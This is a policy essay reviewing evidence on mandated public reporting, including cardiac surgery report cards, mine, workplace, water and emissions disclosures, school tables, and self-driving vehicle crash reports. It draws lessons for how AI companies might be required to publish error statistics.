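| Readmitted with heart failure | −0.2 points | +2.1 points |
| Readmitted with another heart attack | No clear change | +0.4 points |
| Died | No clear change | +0.3 to +0.8 points (only the higher estimate is significant) |

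Angioplasty is a less invasive alternative to bypass surgery, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into a blocked artery and inflates a balloon to open it. Healthier patients had more surgery and gained very little from it. Sicker patients had fewer procedures, waited longer for them and did considerably worse. The study concludes that the reports harmed patients overall, at least in the short run, and raised costs.

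Dranove and colleagues also used the same data to repeat the older kind of analysis, which covers only people who had bypass surgery. In that analysis, the reports seemed to reduce deaths within a year by about one percentage point, much as Peterson's team had found. Hospitals could therefore report a real fall in deaths after surgery while the sickest heart attack patients did worse.

The reports also did some good. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which presumably handle difficult cases better. The average severity of bypass patients' illness stayed about the same at those hospitals and fell sharply at the others.

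This design is much stronger than a comparison of death rates after surgery, but only two states adopted the reports, so any other change in their cardiac care at about the same time could distort the results. When the two states are compared only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, the results for sicker patients' health are similar, but the increase in spending is no longer statistically significant.

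The size of the harm is also hard to explain. Readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.1 points among sicker patients, but angioplasties fell by at most 1.7 points and bypass operations hardly changed. Even if every missing angioplasty had led to a readmission, that would not account for the whole increase. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and other changes in care, which their data don't record, caused the rest of the increase. That may be right, but it means nobody has observed a large part of the supposed mechanism.

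The data end in 1994, so they can't show what happened once hospitals had time to train or replace surgeons. Dranove and colleagues acknowledge that the long-run benefits could be large.

### Angioplasty and the evidence against avoidance

New York later published death rates for angioplasty too. Almost 80% of the doctors who answered a survey there agreed that publication had influenced their decisions about angioplasty for high-risk patients (Robeznieks, 2005, *Publication of mortality data affects angioplasty rates*).

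In 2012 Karen Joynt and colleagues compared Medicare heart attack patients in three states that published angioplasty results (New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts) with those in nearby states that didn't. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the reporting states had an angioplasty, compared with 42.7% in the others. Massachusetts is the most useful comparison because it began reporting during the period studied. Before that, its doctors used angioplasty about as often as doctors in the non-reporting states, and afterwards they used it less often.

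The difference extends to other treatments for the sickest patients. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory* covers patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly can't pump enough blood. Hospitals in reporting states were less likely to give them a mechanical device to support circulation. New York responded to such concerns by leaving some of the most unstable angioplasty patients out of its published rates, but the study notes that doctors have remained cautious even after major changes in policy.

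Peterson and colleagues disputed that New York's surgeons were avoiding patients. If they had been, more New Yorkers should have gone to other states for surgery, but the share who did so fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. Elderly heart attack patients in New York also became significantly more likely to have bypass surgery once the reports began.

Both facts are compatible with surgeons avoiding sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues also found that bypass surgery increased, but only among healthier patients. A patient whom one surgeon rejects as too ill may also be too ill to travel to another, and may be treated with drugs instead.

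The evidence that publication changed whom doctors treated is stronger than the evidence that it caused more deaths. Joynt and colleagues found no significant difference in overall mortality between reporting and non-reporting states. Doctors may have been right to skip some procedures because they would not have helped dying patients.

### Wisconsin and Ontario

Judith Hibbard and colleagues compared three groups of hospitals in Wisconsin. An alliance of employers published ratings of 24 hospitals in one part of the state. The researchers randomly assigned hospitals elsewhere to receive their own ratings privately or to receive nothing. The hospitals with published ratings reported starting the most projects to improve care, especially in obstetrics, where many had scored badly. A follow-up study found that their obstetric results also improved more.

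This suggests that publication motivates hospitals more than private feedback does. But the researchers didn't choose the published group at random, so its hospitals may have differed in other ways. Hospitals that start badly also tend to improve somewhat by chance alone.

*Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu, Donovan and colleagues, 2009) describes a trial in Ontario that avoided the first problem by assigning all of its hospitals at random. Researchers recruited 86 hospital organizations and published reports on half of them in January 2004 and on the rest in September 2005. They compared care in the two groups between April 2004 and March 2005, before the second group's results came out.

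The reports covered 12 measures of care for heart attacks and six for heart failure, but not death rates. One measure was how many suitable patients received aspirin within six hours. A hospital can't do well on these measures just by treating healthier people, because each covers only patients who should get the treatment. The researchers sent their own nurses to read the patient records, so that hospitals couldn't manipulate the data.

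The first reports received a lot of attention, including 28 television stories and 41 newspaper articles, but they barely changed the care that was measured:

| | Published early | Published late | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended heart attack care given | 57.4% → 65.6% | 56.5% → 63.6% | +1.5 points (−2.2 to +5.1) |
| Recommended heart failure care given | 54.8% → 54.6% | 51.8% → 53.6% | +0.6 points (−4.5 to +5.7) |
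| Heart attack patients who died within 30 days | 11.7% → 9.8% | 12.2% → 12.2% | −2.5 points (−4.9 to −0.1) |

Only two of the 18 individual measures improved significantly more in the early group, and about one would be expected to do so by chance. Some measures improved greatly in both groups. The share of suitable heart attack patients who received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, within 12 hours rose from 28% to 74% in the early group and from 32% to 71% in the late group. Without the late group for comparison, the early group's improvement might have been attributed to public reporting.

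Even so, 73% of hospitals in the early group reported starting at least one project to improve heart attack care because of the report, compared with 47% in the late group. A hospital can start a project without changing much for patients, so surveys like Wisconsin's may overstate the effect of publication. Tu and colleagues also suggest that hospitals worked on different problems, which would make an average across all of them hard to change.

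The lower death rate is the most intriguing result. Hospitals couldn't have produced it to improve their ratings, because nobody was publishing death rates. If the difference is real, early publication saved about 25 lives per 1,000 heart attack patients. But the difference only just reached statistical significance, and it was one of many secondary outcomes the researchers tested.

Tu and colleagues suggest that many small local improvements together led to the drop in deaths. For example, ten hospitals in the early group began letting emergency doctors give clot-dissolving drugs without first consulting a specialist. But emergency doctors came to make this decision more often in both groups, by about the same amount. The early group did improve more at giving the drugs before moving patients to intensive care. It would take another trial to know whether the drop in deaths was due to chance.

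The trial may also have understated the effect of regular reporting. Ontario published early results only once, and the data were already about three to five years old. Some hospitals in the late group improved after hearing about the first reports, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

### What the reviews conclude

The most cautious summary comes from Cochrane, an organization known for strict reviews of medical evidence. Metcalfe, Rios Diaz and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of public release of performance data on the behaviour of healthcare*, accepted only 12 studies, which covered 7,570 providers and 3.3 million clinical encounters. These are its findings:

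| What publication might affect | Finding | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' use of health care | Little or no long-term difference | Low |
| Providers' decisions about care | Little or no long-term difference | Low |
| Providers' performance | Little or no difference | Low |
| Patients' health | Slight improvement in some outcomes | Low |
| Disadvantaged patients | Effects may differ (one study) | Low |
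| Purchasers' decisions | No evidence | |
| Harmful side effects | No evidence | |

In Cochrane's terms, low certainty means the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate. "No evidence" of harm means only that none of the 12 studies provided any, so the slight improvement in patients' health doesn't account for people whom doctors declined to treat. The studies also varied widely. According to NZ Doctor, they ranged from heart attacks to hip replacements, and some results reached the public by mail and others on posters. Metcalfe and colleagues concluded that the evidence was inadequate to guide policy directly.

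Reviews that include more studies are more favorable. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (2016) combined ten studies and estimated that mortality was about 15% lower with public reporting. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) found 45 studies published from 2000 to 2020, most of which reported positive effects. But a review can't correct a bias that its studies share. If many of them count deaths only among people who had a procedure, combining them makes the estimate more precise without showing what happened to everyone else.

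### Lost business and professional pride

Surgeons' response to the reports is puzzling if patients ignored them. Schneider and Epstein surveyed Pennsylvania patients who had undergone heart surgery and found that only 12% had known about the report before their operation. Doctors who refer patients have more expertise, but *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral* reports that New York cardiologists also made little use of the figures. When surveyed in 2011, after 20 years of public reporting, nearly all of them knew about the reports, but they rarely discussed them with patients.

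Studies disagree about whether badly rated hospitals lost patients. According to MDedge, Ashish Jha and Epstein examined New York's data from 1989 to 2002 and found that ratings did not change hospitals' market shares. In *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, Cutler, Huckman and Landrum focused on hospitals the state had identified as unusually bad. These hospitals lost some of their healthier patients to competitors, and their risk-adjusted death rates later fell. Part of that improvement may have been chance, since a hospital often gets the worst rating in an unlucky year.

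The ratings had a clearer effect on surgeons' careers. Jha and Epstein found that surgeons with poor ratings were more likely to stop practicing. Their departure could make surgery safer even if no surgeon improved, provided the ones who left were worse surgeons and hadn't just treated sicker patients.

In a 2013 study of Pennsylvania's surgeons, the economist Jonathan Kolstad separated two motives, one of which was money. He estimated how patients' choices responded to quality before and after the reports, and used this to estimate how much business each surgeon stood to gain or lose. The amount differed among surgeons, partly because some had more competitors nearby.

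The other motive was professional pride. Surgeons had always known how many of their own patients died, but until the report they couldn't easily tell how their risk-adjusted results compared with their colleagues'. Kolstad measured how far each surgeon's reported result differed from what the surgeon could have worked out earlier, and tested whether those who got bad news improved more. Surgeons responded about four times as strongly to this news as to the financial incentive.

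The result helps explain why publication can matter when hardly any patients read the figures. But it depends on a statistical model to separate surgeons' motives. Kolstad also measured improvement by risk-adjusted deaths among patients who had surgery, so if surgeons selected patients in ways the adjustment missed, the effect would look like better surgery. A surgeon ashamed of a bad rating has as much reason to avoid risky patients as one who fears losing business.

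If pride is the main motive, a confidential report to each surgeon might work nearly as well and do less harm. Northern New England's results are consistent with that, but Wisconsin's hospitals responded more when the ratings were public. The blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (Healthcare Economist, 2012) concludes from Chen and Meinecke's study and Dranove's that report cards improve quality only when they are public, and that this is also when doctors start selecting patients.

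### Publishing results for everyone who needed help

Hospital outcome reports changed conduct, including which patients doctors treated. The death rate among accepted patients can fall because a surgeon improved or because the surgeon accepted fewer high-risk patients, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Better risk adjustment reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the person deciding whether to accept a case will usually know something that isn't in the reported data.

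A safer design counts everyone with the illness, including people who had no procedure. A hospital that denies a heart attack patient an operation must still count the death if the patient dies. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness in the 1990s, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that doctors there shifted surgery toward healthier patients. Heart failure among heart attack patients in those two states fell by 0.6 points relative to states without reports. These results are only mildly encouraging, because the two states' reports relied on cruder data and may have had little influence.

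Counting everyone works best for emergencies, when a hospital can't easily send patients away before they enter the records. For planned surgery, a regulator would need to know about people who asked for an operation and didn't get one. It could require hospitals to report each referral and what happened to the patient over the next year, whoever treated them. This would cost more than counting deaths in the operating hospital, and a hospital would sometimes be blamed for the outcome of a patient it had rightly judged too frail for surgery.

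Leaving the riskiest patients out of the figures, as New York did for some angioplasties, takes less work and removes much of the reason to refuse them. But the public then can't see from the figures how well hospitals treat the patients most likely to die, and doctors have a new reason to classify borderline patients as exempt.

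## Pollution, mine safety and school reports

A heart patient can ask for another surgeon, but a miner may have no other employer nearby, and a family downwind of a factory may never have bought anything from it. If publishing statistics about mines and factories improves their conduct, the pressure has to come from investors, workers, neighbors or other companies. The same is true of AI systems that screen job or loan applicants.

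### Mine-safety records in financial reports

In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial reform, required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their American mines' safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public, so any effect of the rule must have come from making them more visible, especially to investors.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) found that injuries and citations for safety violations each fell by about 11% at mines owned by SEC-registered companies, relative to other mines. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, gives slightly different figures for the 151 registered owners: 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer injuries.

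Productivity also seems to have fallen, which is a good reason to think conduct changed. Taking more care slows work, whereas merely reporting fewer injuries wouldn't reduce output. And government inspectors write the citations, so a mine can't reduce them by changing its own paperwork.

Investors did react to the disclosures. An earlier version of the research, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they disclosed an imminent-danger order, which inspectors issue when miners are at immediate risk.

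The main weakness is that SEC-registered mine owners may differ from other owners in ways that mattered at the time. In April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion killed 29 miners at a West Virginia mine owned by Massey Energy, a listed company. The disaster may have made other listed companies more careful even without the disclosure requirement.

### Press releases about workplace violations

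The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects most other American workplaces, has used publicity more aggressively. Starting in 2009, it sent a press release to local media and trade publications whenever it fined a facility at least $40,000 for violations, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off as a natural experiment. A facility with a $41,000 fine has probably behaved much like one with a $39,000 fine, but only the first gets a press release. After a release, other facilities complied substantially better with the rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release.

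The 210 figure is a ratio of two estimates, so it would shrink if inspections deter violations better than Johnson estimated. The effect may also depend on local conditions. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers, and an article from the American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the releases' effect. Because each release describes one case, the study is more direct evidence for publicizing serious violations than for publishing quarterly statistics.

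### Drinking-water reports in the mail

A 1996 law requires American water suppliers to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Larger suppliers must mail it, while smaller ones can use cheaper methods. Bennear and Olmstead's *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008) followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and is the source of the earlier estimate that mailed reports reduced violations by 30% to 44%. Severe health violations fell even more, by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project, so the improvement went beyond filing paperwork on time.

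These are the largest effects in this group of studies, and perhaps the least certain. They come from a single state, and large suppliers may have been improving for other reasons. Suppliers also usually collect their own water samples, so some could have reduced their reported violations by choosing more carefully when and where to test.

A national follow-up partly answers the first objection. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, matched similar suppliers across the country and compared them from 1990 to 2001. They again found that disclosure reduced health-based violations, although some results were less robust than others. The Transparency Policy Project notes that Congress's audit office was less optimistic about the water reports in a 2011 report.

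### Greenhouse-gas reports, and where the emissions went

Households can complain to their local water utility or vote out the officials who run it. Greenhouse gases harm people worldwide, and few of them have any influence over the company that emits the gases. Since 2013, British companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to state their emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies elsewhere in the EU.

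The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10%, so the companies hadn't simply shrunk, and their profit margins hardly changed. The figures come from the EU's emissions trading system, which makes large plants pay for what they emit and requires independent verifiers to check the amounts. The plants had reported to this system in the same way since before the rule, so a change in counting can't explain the drop.

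The estimated effect may depend a good deal on whether the emissions data are verified. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated that the same British rule cut emissions by about 16%, twice the estimate of Downar and colleagues, who point out that the 2019 study relied on companies' voluntary reports and on private estimates. The two studies also cover different sets of companies, so the difference in data may not fully explain the gap.

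Twenty-four companies is a small group, and anything else that changed for British companies around 2013 could have affected the result. The data don't cover plants outside Europe, so Downar and colleagues can't rule out that companies shifted emissions there. The data also leave out suppliers, so a factory that shuts down its own generator and buys electricity instead will look cleaner in the study, no matter what fuel the power company burns.

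A comparable American rule produced clearer evidence that emissions moved. Since 2010, facilities that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year have had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures in a searchable form. Power plants of every size already reported their emissions to the government, but the records were hard to find and use. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, used those records to compare plants above and below the threshold from 2004 to 2018:

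| Power plants | Change in emissions per unit of electricity |
|---|---|
| All plants that had to report | −7% |
| Reporting plants of listed companies | −10% |
| Exempt plants whose owners also had reporting plants | +25% to +56% |

The bigger cuts at listed companies suggest that shareholders again played a part. But companies with both kinds of plant apparently moved dirtier production to the plants that didn't have to report. In the later journal version, Yang and colleagues conclude that the reduction disappears at the level of the whole company.

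Measured in tons, the shift is probably smaller than the percentages suggest. If a plant that emits a million tons a year becomes 7% cleaner at the same output, it emits 70,000 fewer tons. If an exempt plant that emits 15,000 tons becomes 56% dirtier, it adds 8,400. The owner would need more than eight such plants to offset the reduction, and each plant's emissions can rise only to 25,000 tons before it has to report too. The study measures emissions per unit of electricity, and a company's average rate can stay flat while its total emissions fall.

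Cheap natural gas is another complication, because it was displacing coal in the same years and may have changed large plants more than small ones. According to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), reporting plants were 55% more likely to switch to cleaner fuels, but some would surely have switched without the rule.

Outside the power industry, Tomar, in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that American facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the data came out. Managers seem to have used the data to compare their facilities with their peers'. Like the surgeons who responded to learning their rank, they acted on the comparison, but apparently out of fear of future legislation rather than pride. Few of these facilities had data from before the rule, so Tomar had to estimate their earlier emissions. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues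 found that emissions from companies affected by the American rule fell relative to the size of their business, but not in absolute terms.

### Toxic releases and the air monitors

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, shows what can go wrong when nobody verifies the figures. It publishes the amounts of toxic chemicals that more than 21,000 American industrial facilities release into the air, water and ground. Supporters of disclosure have long cited it as a success because reported releases fell steeply, but the facilities supply the figures themselves, and the law lets them estimate releases instead of measuring them.

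De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA monitors. The monitors did not always show the large drops that plants reported.

This doesn't prove that any particular plant lied. A monitor may be upwind of the plant or pick up the same chemical from traffic. A plant can also legally report less pollution, without emitting any less, by switching to an estimation method that gives a lower figure.

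De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the first digits of the reported numbers. In many kinds of data, about 30% of numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% start with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. If the monitor readings for a chemical follow this pattern, accurate reports of its emissions should roughly follow it too. Reports that don't may contain guesses, although the test can't show whether the guesses are too high or too low.

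Some errors make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica investigated a facility that the inventory listed as releasing dangerous amounts of pollution, and found that it had released no such amounts. The false data had been on EPA's website without causing a public outcry or any enforcement. If nobody reacted to a figure that alarming, publication probably put little pressure on polluters.

Reported emissions can depend heavily on how companies must estimate them. Under President Biden, EPA changed the method oil and gas companies must use to calculate their methane emissions. *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (Santarsiero and Braun, 2026) reports that one industry consultant expected some companies' reported emissions to rise four to ten times as a result, while another put the increase at roughly 16%. Many oil and gas companies publicly asked the Trump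 administration to keep the greenhouse-gas reporting program, but their industry lobbied privately to weaken the new methane rule. AI companies might similarly accept a duty to publish error rates and focus on influencing what counts as an error.

### Wales stops publishing its school tables

Most studies of disclosure look at what happens when publication starts, but in the early 2000s Wales stopped publishing the tables that compared its secondary schools' exam results. England kept publishing its tables, and pupils in both countries still took GCSEs, the exams at age 16. *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2013) compared pupils' progress in the two countries before and after the change.

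After Wales abolished school league tables, its schools became markedly less effective than English ones. The average pupil lost about two GCSE grades in total, equivalent to getting a C instead of a B in two subjects, according to Teaching Times' *Impact Of School Performance Information On Pupil Progress*. Tes' *Abolishing league tables impacts results* reports that pupils at the worst-performing quarter of schools lost three grades, while schools in the top quarter showed no effect. Pupils switching schools could hardly explain a fall in the national average, so the tables had presumably pressed weak schools to teach better, or at least to get better exam results.

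The study's main weakness is that it measures schools by the same exam results that the tables published, and those results can improve without better teaching. English schools still had a reason to raise their position by steering pupils toward easier subjects or last-minute drilling. Welsh schools no longer had that reason, so some of the gap may reflect less gaming in Wales. Wales had also begun to run its own education policy in 1999, so the tables weren't the only difference between the two countries.

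Wales reversed the policy in 2011. The University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice* partly credits the study, though the university employed the researchers and has an interest in showing that their work has influence.

The United States may soon provide a second test of what happens when mandated disclosure ends. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end greenhouse-gas reporting for 46 categories of emitters. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) then postponed the next reports from March 31 to October 30, 2026, and in August the industry still expected an overhaul. Power plants also report to the Energy Department, and if that continues, researchers could check whether the plants become dirtier again once EPA's more convenient figures disappear. In most other industries, ending the reports would also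 eliminate the data needed for such a study.

### Report cards in Pakistani villages

The best-designed study in this group is *Report Cards* (Andrabi, Das and Khwaja, 2017), which covers Pakistani villages where families could switch among several public and private schools. Half of the villages, chosen at random, received report cards with test scores, so the two halves should have differed only by chance before the cards arrived.

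In the villages with report cards, test scores rose by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. Private schools' fees fell by 17%, and primary enrollment rose by 4.5%. Fees may have fallen because some schools had been charging for a reputation they didn't deserve. Once parents could compare scores, those schools would have had to teach better or charge less.

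Because the researchers organized the testing, schools had less room to manipulate the scores than they would have had with their own exams. For the same reason, the study can't show what would happen after ten years of official report cards, once schools had learned what the test covers. Similar programs in other countries have had mixed results, according to the World Bank.

### Which of these conditions AI deployment meets

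Choice helped in Pakistan, but the mines, workplaces and Massachusetts water suppliers seem to have improved without it. The source of the figures is a better guide to which results to trust:

| Disclosure | Who produces or checks the figure | Who could put pressure on the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety records | Government inspectors | Investors |
| OSHA press releases | Government inspectors | Workers |
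| British carbon reports | Independent verifiers | Investors, staff and customers |
| School tables in England | Exam boards | Parents and officials |
| Pakistani report cards | Researchers | Parents |
| Drinking-water reports | Mostly the supplier | Households, as voters |
| Toxics Release Inventory | The polluter | Neighbors and the press |
| Proposed AI statistics | The AI company | Investors, staff, business clients and users |

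Investors and employees could both put pressure on AI companies. Google and Meta are listed, and developers compete for researchers who can easily find another job. If factory owners obey safety rules because they fear their workers' reaction, AI managers might do the same. A legislature could use this pressure by requiring listed companies to include their error and incident figures in their financial reports, as mine owners do with safety records.

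The companies also have ways to improve. A bank can send more disputed charges to a clerk, and a developer can retrain a model that keeps getting a certain kind of question wrong. But a mine owner who gets a citation knows which rule the mine broke, and a water supplier knows the legal limit for lead. An AI company with a 3% error rate has no such standard, so its managers could only compare that rate with other companies' rates.

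AI statistics lack the outside check that most of the more convincing cases have. Regulators could come closer to the mine-safety model by having their own staff or hired auditors draw and grade the sample. Without that, a fall in reported errors would be weak evidence of better conduct, much like a fall in reported toxic releases.

A reporting threshold could also recreate the power-plant problem. If only companion chatbots, or only products with many users, have to report, a company could steer its riskiest conversations to a product that doesn't have to. Legislators can make this harder by counting all of a company's products together when they decide whether it must report.

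Finally, the mine and power-plant researchers could measure change because records existed before the new rules. Most AI companies have published nothing comparable. A law could require them to start counting errors a year before the first publication, using the final definitions, and give these figures to the regulator. Otherwise nobody will know the error rates from before companies had a reason to lower them.

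## Crash and disengagement reports for self-driving vehicles

Companies that test self-driving vehicles in California have had to report on them since 2014, probably longer than companies that deploy any other kind of AI. The compulsory figures have never been enough to tell outsiders which company's vehicles are safest, even though counting should be easy, because the vehicles record most of what they do and a mile is a clearer unit than a conversation.

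### Miles per disengagement

California's original measure was the disengagement, a switch out of self-driving mode for safety reasons. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, gives the official definition. A disengagement occurred when the technology failed, when safety required the test driver to take over immediately, or, if nobody was at the wheel, when safety required turning the technology off.

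Each company with a testing permit reported its disengagements and test miles once a year. A company with 100,000 miles and 50 disengagements averaged 2,000 miles per disengagement.

A company could raise this ratio without improving its software. Suppose its vehicles need one disengagement per 1,000 miles in the city and one per 10,000 miles in the suburbs:

| | City miles | Suburban miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
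|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80,000 | 20,000 | 80 + 2 = 82 | 1,220 |
| Next year, on easier roads | 20,000 | 80,000 | 20 + 8 = 28 | 3,571 |
| Next year, same roads, drivers told to intervene half as often | 80,000 | 20,000 | 40 + 1 = 41 | 2,439 |

A company can nearly triple its miles driven per disengagement by moving its tests to the suburbs. It can double the figure by telling safety drivers to intervene less often, but this makes the tests more dangerous for everybody else on the road. A company that seeks out the worst junctions to find faults would score badly, although it might be learning the most.

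Miles per disengagement is easy to misread even when it is reported accurately. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 miles per disengagement prevents 50 disengagements in every 100,000 miles, but going from 10,000 to 11,000 prevents fewer than one. On its crash statistics page, *Safety Impact*, the robotaxi company Waymo makes the same objection to miles per crash and uses crashes per mile instead.

*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), in which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025, warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports left out simulations, private roads, other states, and driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to charge passengers. Waymo, the only company with such a permit for driverless service, drove 32.3 million miles with passengers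 in California from 2023 to September 2025. The state's figures therefore covered testing better than commercial service.

### What California counts now

New rules that the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026 end the disengagement reports and replace them with these measures:

| Measure | What counts | When companies must report it |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it | Testing and deployment |
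| Hard braking | The vehicle slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| System failure | A malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
| Miles driven | All miles | Testing and deployment |
| Crashes | The same details as in federal reports | Testing and deployment |

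California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* presents the mileage requirement as part of an expansion of crash reporting. Crash reports must continue even if the federal government drops its own reporting requirement.

A braking threshold is a better definition than a driver's judgment because a sensor can measure it the same way in every vehicle. But the threshold leaves out slow streets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo crashes with human crashes, and nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less. A company could also report fewer braking events by making its vehicles slower to brake, which would be dangerous when a child steps into the road.

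The count of immobilizations is useful because the DMV used to learn about stuck vehicles from social media and the news. During a power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's vehicles stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. But the new count might miss many such stops. A vehicle that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives off, on its own or after advice from a remote assistant, apparently isn't included, because nobody had to retrieve it or drive it.

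### The federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal auto-safety regulator, began requiring crash reports nationwide in 2021. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* applies to the manufacturers and operators named in it. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road.

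Companies must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. For both kinds of system, the order covers crashes in which somebody died or went to the hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person. For automated driving systems, it also covers crashes that led to a tow or to property damage above a set amount. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days of learning about them, and less severe ones monthly.

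These terms date from June 2025, when NHTSA's third amendment took effect. Previously, companies had to report some crashes within one day and file even when they had nothing to report. The amendment also set a property damage threshold for reporting and stopped most duplicate reports. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says the amendment "significantly eases" some of the obligations.

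The damage threshold makes the reports more useful but makes it hard to compare counts from before and after the change. Teoh and two colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, read the reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged that 78% of the 736 genuine crashes were too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. One earlier report described a vehicle that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. A drop in the number of reports after June 2025 would therefore, on its own, be weak evidence that driving had improved.

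According to Mondaq, the order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule. Companies have continued to report regardless. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), the newest federal file ran to August 2026.

The most serious omission is mileage. NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive or how many they operate, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal data alone. In February, Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or about one per 57,000 miles. Even if the mileage estimate is right, 14 crashes is such a small sample that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

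Some companies also detect a larger share of their vehicles' crashes than others do. A robotaxi has cameras on all sides and a constant data link, but the maker of a privately owned car may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a company with better data links may therefore report more crashes. Similarly, hospitals that scan more patients for blood clots report more of them.

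Jang reduced 3,773 federal filings on automated driving systems to 2,450 usable crash records and found that companies fill in the same form differently. For a vehicle with no driver aboard, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who filtered for "None" from 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

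Tows are also an unreliable sign of a severe crash, because operators often collect a vehicle that can't restart its self-driving mode, however light the damage. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159, although the automated vehicle was usually the one standing still.

### Cruise's missing 20 feet

On October 2, 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. According to the Assembly briefing, the DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before it showed the dragging.

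Cruise hadn't fully reported the crash to NHTSA either. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to settle with NHTSA, and later a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. Losing its business cost Cruise far more than these penalties. It never regained permission to operate without a driver, and by the end of 2024 its owner, General Motors, had announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis.

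The case gives other companies a strong reason to report a serious crash fully, at least when there is video. It gives them less reason to do so for a minor crash on an empty street, where the company may hold the only record.

### Tesla's late and redacted reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (Shepardson, 2025). Two months later NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed more than 100 reports and asked Tesla to explain why each was late. Early information pointed to faulty communication modules in some vehicles. Tesla had also realized that some of its data sources weren't picking up crashes as intended, and had begun searching its older data.

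NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the regulator had learned about from a newspaper. Tesla's answers were due by November 21, 2025. Failing to answer fully could cost it up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. NHTSA's questions about lost data suggest that some of the delay may have been accidental, but even an accidental delay makes the company look better until the crashes are reported.

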